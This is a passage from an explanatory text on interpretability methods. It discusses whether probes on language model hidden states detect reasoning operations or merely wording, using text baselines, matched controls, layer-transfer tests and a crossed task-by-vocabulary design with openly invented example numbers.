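| Direct mapping | Writing "buys 4 more" as "+ 4" |
| Decomposition | Dividing a seven-sided shape into triangles |
| Recall | Stating the formula for a circle's area |
| Deduction | Concluding that a whole number above 3 is at least 4 |
| Algebraic manipulation | Turning x + y = 10 into y = 10 − x |
| Arithmetic computation | Working out that 10 − 3 = 7 |
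| Final answer | Stating the result |

Seven people checked 84 of the spans, and three people labelled each one. At least two of the three agreed on 81 spans, and GPT-5 chose the majority label for 64 of the 84 (76%). Random labelling errors would make the operations look less separate than they are, but errors that follow the wording, such as labelling every span that contains "therefore" as a deduction, would make them look more separate.

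Jeong and colleagues first reduced the hidden states to seven dimensions chosen to separate the labels. For each operation, they then computed a difference-of-means direction between its spans and all the others. They fitted everything on training spans and scored held-out ones. Without the reduction, the average AUROC in Qwen3-8B was still 0.938, so the choice of dimensions did not create the result.

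### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the words of each span, without any hidden states. Jeong and colleagues trained two on word counts, one of which gave more weight to distinctive words, and kept the better one. They trained another classifier on nothing but the span's position in the response. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight operations, with hidden states averaged over each span's tokens:

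| Model | Position only | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Assuming normally distributed scores, the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B correspond to a d of about 1.5 for text and 2.2 for hidden states. Word counts alone can therefore produce an effect two thirds as large as the one from hidden states, which the hidden-state figure by itself would not reveal.

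The hidden states' advantage shows that word frequencies within the span don't explain all of the separation, but the rest may not come from the operation. The text classifier received at most 50 tokens per span, while the hidden states could also reflect everything the model had written before. The classifier also had to learn what each word indicates from at most 300 spans per operation. A language model has learned from its training that "compute" and "calculate" are similar, so a probe can generalise from one to the other. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), increasing the number of labels from 500 to about 5,000 raised the AUROC of a word-count classifier for toxic text from 0.836 to 0.904.

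A text baseline can never rule out text as the source, because the model computes its hidden states from the text and GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading it. The comparison tests only whether a particular simple classifier is enough to predict the labels from the text.

Wording can account for most of a probe's success. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used hidden states from 22 models to predict how well evidence supports a medical claim. The median AUROC was 0.718, but the signal came largely from wording and did not carry over to other medical topics or evidence-grading systems. In Nabi's comparison of reasoning and factual questions, word counts did almost as well as hidden states.

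The embedding can also serve as an easy text baseline when researchers average over tokens. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to distinguish ten emotions. The probe on the embeddings was 54.5% accurate, almost the same as a word-count classifier at 54.6%, and the probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. Plotting d from depth zero therefore shows roughly how much vocabulary contributes. This doesn't work for the last token alone, because its embedding contains no information about the other words.

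### Matched spans and rival vocabulary

Jeong and colleagues also compared each span with two others, one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. They checked which of the two scored closer to the first span along the direction for the first span's operation. If the direction tracked only wording, the span with similar words should have been closer. The paraphrase and distractor triplets test whole-sentence distances in a similar way.

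The third span was typically closer for all eight operations, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only five. The exceptions were recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic computation. For arithmetic, the median advantage was 0.45 (95% CI −0.19 to 0.88), compared with 4.68 for extraction. So the evidence is weakest for the operation most relevant to the running example. The matching also controlled only for overall word overlap, and two spans that share most of their words can still differ in the one word that identifies the operation.

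In a rival-vocabulary test, the probe was applied to held-out spans that contained words typical of a different operation. These words came from lists of the 5% of words most typical of each operation in the training spans. The average AUROC was 0.919 in Qwen3-8B and 0.884 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a misleading word usually didn't override the rest of the span. But these spans could also contain words typical of their own operation, and the probe may have relied on those. The related token-insertion test adds a category's words to texts outside that category.

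*Structured but Silent* (2026) used a harsher version of this test and found a much larger effect. It trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query requires. Each query has three labels, and the probes got all three right for 94% of ordinary queries, but for only 60% of 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. Accuracy fell from 83% to 39% for a classifier based on word counts, and from 84% to 37% for one based on sentence embeddings, which can recognise synonyms. The probes therefore had information that the text classifiers lacked, but much of the probes' accuracy on ordinary queries must have depended on wording too.

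Arithmetic might also be identifiable from its mathematical notation alone. When Jeong and colleagues kept only spans in which 50 to 75% of tokens were digits or mathematical symbols, arithmetic computation still had an AUROC of 0.816. This was the lowest AUROC among the five operations in that test, which used only 49 spans in total.

Position in the response matters because models tend to extract information at the start and give the answer at the end. Jeong and colleagues divided the responses into fifths and tested the probe within each one. The average AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973, so position differences between fifths can't explain the separation. Order within a fifth and wording typical of that part of a response could still help the probe.

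### Identical tokens in different contexts

In another test, Jeong and colleagues held the token constant. For each pair of operations, they took the tokens that were among the ten most frequent in both. For deduction and decomposition, these were "a", "is", "of", "so", "that", "the" and "to". In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, occurrences of these tokens from the two operations were mixed together. They gradually separated in the middle and later layers, then mixed again somewhat at the end.

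This separation must come from context, as with the word "current" in articles on different subjects, but it may reflect only which words came before. This result is also presented as plots, without an effect size for each layer.

The whole spans followed a similar curve, with separation highest in the middle layers of all three models. In one analysis, six of the eight operations peaked between layers 16 and 22, near the middle of a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B. But averaging over a span's tokens often gave strong separation in earlier layers too. A few telling words could explain this early signal, since an average includes them and a single token from the middle of the span usually doesn't. The scores of individual tokens support this explanation, because they varied widely within a span in the early layers and became more even towards the middle.

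To test whether the preceding text contributes to the signal, Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The token's score along its own operation's direction fell by 0.44 on average, a statistically significant drop for five operations. Blocking a random earlier stretch of text usually had a smaller effect. So at the start of a span, part of the signal comes from what the model has just written. But blocking those 30 tokens removes both their vocabulary and their reasoning, so this test can't separate the two.

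As a comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with five functions of sentences in a Harry Potter novel, such as asking a question or making an assertion. Blocking the preceding text did not lower the probe's scores for these functions overall. But the probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.665 at its best layer, so there was little signal to lose.

### Grid puzzles matched for appearance

Puzzles made of coloured grids have no topic vocabulary, and researchers can measure their surface features exactly. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 such puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, written as rows of numbers, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A program builds every puzzle from a layout (what the grid looks like), a selector (which objects change) and an action (what happens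 to them, such as recolouring or moving).

The researchers recorded the hidden state at the bracket that closes the third example, then averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They measured how often a puzzle was closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, where chance is 50%. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, layout gave the strongest grouping. Grouping by action rose from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39, compared with 62.5% for layout at layer 39. The closing bracket's embedding is the same in every puzzle, so "layer 0" must be the output of the first layer. Three other models showed the same shift, with grouping by action rising from 61–62% to 68–70%.

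Puzzles with the same action may also look alike. Mondorf and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, comparing only puzzles with the same type of layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, the peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. The visual features alone, including the number and size of objects, reached 60.0% on the same comparisons. Matching substantially reduced the grouping by action in the early and late layers.

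The measured features therefore explain little of the grouping at the peak and much more of it near the input and output. This resembles the token-identity results, where surface information was weakest around the middle layers and partly recovered later. Unmeasured features could still contribute, since an action such as painting a checkerboard leaves a recognisable pattern in the output grid. Mondorf and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the models use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

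### Moving a probe to another layer

Some researchers use transfer between layers to test whether an early peak is superficial. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied jealousy and two factors that cause it, another person's superiority and how much the area of comparison matters to the narrator. For each factor, they used 200 pairs of short scenes that had the same sentence structure and differed only in that factor. In eight models, the difference-of-means direction became almost perfectly accurate in the middle to late layers. In the two larger Gemma 3 models, accuracy for some factors also peaked in very early layers, but probes trained there did poorly on later layers. Shou and Guan conclude that the early peaks may reflect cues such as wording or sentence length, but they do not report the transfer scores.

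A direction found in early layers may stop working in later layers because it tracked a word that lost influence, or because the model moved the same information to another direction, as with the early task vectors that later layers rotated. Failed transfer alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for a model's preferences formed two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. They transferred well among the later layers but poorly between the groups, whose directions were close to perpendicular. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a sharper break in a model that solves puzzles. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers, while those from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly across the middle layers.

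Successful transfer between layers is just as ambiguous, because it measures whether a direction is stable, and both words and meanings can have stable directions. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes that identify which number a token stands for worked across the layers of a small Llama model. A number's identity is almost purely lexical, yet its direction barely changed with depth.

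A probe trained on one layer can also fail on another because all the hidden states have shifted. The old cut-off may then put every prompt in one category, even though the probe's direction still separates the categories. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* traced one failure, between token positions, to this kind of problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that an early probe did worse than chance on late layers, and lists a shift in the activations as a possible contributor. Scoring transfer with d or AUROC avoids this problem because neither depends on a cut-off.

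### Crossing two tasks with two vocabularies

A crossed design varies task and vocabulary independently. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one to study abstract patterns in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA but share no words. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. Transfer was best in the middle layers, where another probe was less accurate at identifying the word. The probes were applied to what each layer adds to the residual stream rather than to the accumulated hidden state, so the hidden state could still contain the words from earlier layers.

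Arithmetic and translation can be crossed in a similar way:

| | First vocabulary | Second vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | I want the total, not the French: Ann has 3 pens and buys 4 more. | Give a sum rather than a Spanish version: Omar owned five goats, then received six others. |
| Translation | I want the French, not the total: Ann has 3 pens and buys 4 more. | Give a Spanish version rather than a sum: Omar owned five goats, then received six others. |

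The two prompts in each column contain exactly the same words, and the two columns have no words in common. Half of the templates should put the rejected option first ("Not the French, I want the total"), so that word order doesn't reveal the task either. Every prompt ends in a full stop, and the researcher records the hidden state there. Before the first layer, the hidden states are identical across all prompts.

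The researcher then computes three effect sizes at each layer, always on templates held out from fitting:

1. Task d, with vocabulary fixed. Fit the difference-of-means direction between arithmetic and translation in one vocabulary, and measure d on held-out prompts from the same vocabulary. Repeat with the other vocabulary and average the two.

2. Vocabulary d, with task fixed. Do the same for the difference between the two vocabularies, first within arithmetic and then within translation.

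3. Transferred task d. Fit the task direction in one vocabulary and measure d in the other, then reverse the two and average. Keep the sign, because a negative value means the direction points the wrong way in the new vocabulary.

The permutation test described earlier applies to all three. If the spread is the same in every direction and the task gap is equally large in both vocabularies, then

$$d_{\text{transferred}} = d_{\text{task}}\cos\theta$$

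where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vocabularies' task directions. A ratio near 1 means that the model marks the task in the same way whatever the words. A ratio near 0 means that it marks the task separately in each vocabulary, which is the kind of interaction Houghton and colleagues found between words and grammatical classes. Noise in the fitted direction lowers both effect sizes by about the same factor, so the ratio is less sensitive to it than either effect size alone.

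The following numbers are invented, for a decoder with 32 layers:

| Layer | Task d, vocabulary fixed | Vocabulary d, task fixed | Transferred task d | Uncontrolled d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 28 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The last column is what a researcher would get by comparing arithmetic in the first vocabulary with translation in the second, as an ordinary study in effect does. If the effects of task, vocabulary and their interaction are at right angles, and the spread is again the same in every direction, it equals

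$$d_{\text{uncontrolled}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{vocabulary}}^2 + d_{\text{task}}\,d_{\text{transferred}}}$$

The uncontrolled curve is almost flat, even though the other columns change across layers. At layer 4, nearly all of the uncontrolled effect comes from vocabulary. The task is already somewhat readable there, but the direction is almost useless in the other vocabulary, so the readout depends on combinations of particular words, such as "want" with "total". At layer 16, the ratio of transferred to task d is 0.8, so the two vocabularies largely share a task direction.

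The fixed-order account predicts the pattern in the first two rows, where word form dominates early and a shared task representation follows. The third row is evidence against it, because the transferred d should have stayed high or kept rising, as it would in a sequence such as 0.1, 1.4 and 2.2. Task d with vocabulary fixed does keep rising, from 2.0 to 2.4, but that measure also includes differences that exist in only one vocabulary.

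The middle-peak account can explain all three rows. On this account, the full stop's hidden state by layer 28 encodes the upcoming first word of the reply, which may be a number, a French word or a Spanish word. Task d stays high because those replies differ, while the transferred d falls because the difference between a number and a French word is slightly different from that between a number and a Spanish word.

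The model-dependent account is compatible with almost any single table, so testing it would require running the same prompts through several other models. The account would gain support if the transferred d peaked at layer 16 in one decoder but kept rising to the last layer in another of similar size. If the transferred d peaked near the middle in every decoder and near the top in every encoder, the type of model would matter more than the individual model.

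The vocabulary column helps show whether word identity persists. Its values never fall below 2.0 and partly recover by layer 28, as in the studies of token identity. If each cell had the equivalent of 200 independent prompts, the standard errors would be roughly 0.1, so sampling alone would be unlikely to explain either that recovery or the fall in transferred d from 1.6 to 0.9.

This design still can't fully separate the task from the type of answer, because one task ends in a number and the other in a sentence. Asking for the total in French or Spanish words would reduce that difference, and comparing addition with subtraction over the same range of answers would remove most of it. The two vocabularies also use near-synonyms, "total" and "sum", so a direction could transfer because the model treats those words alike. A harder test of the direction would use the prompt "How would a Parisian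 put this?", which names no language and contains no word for translation.
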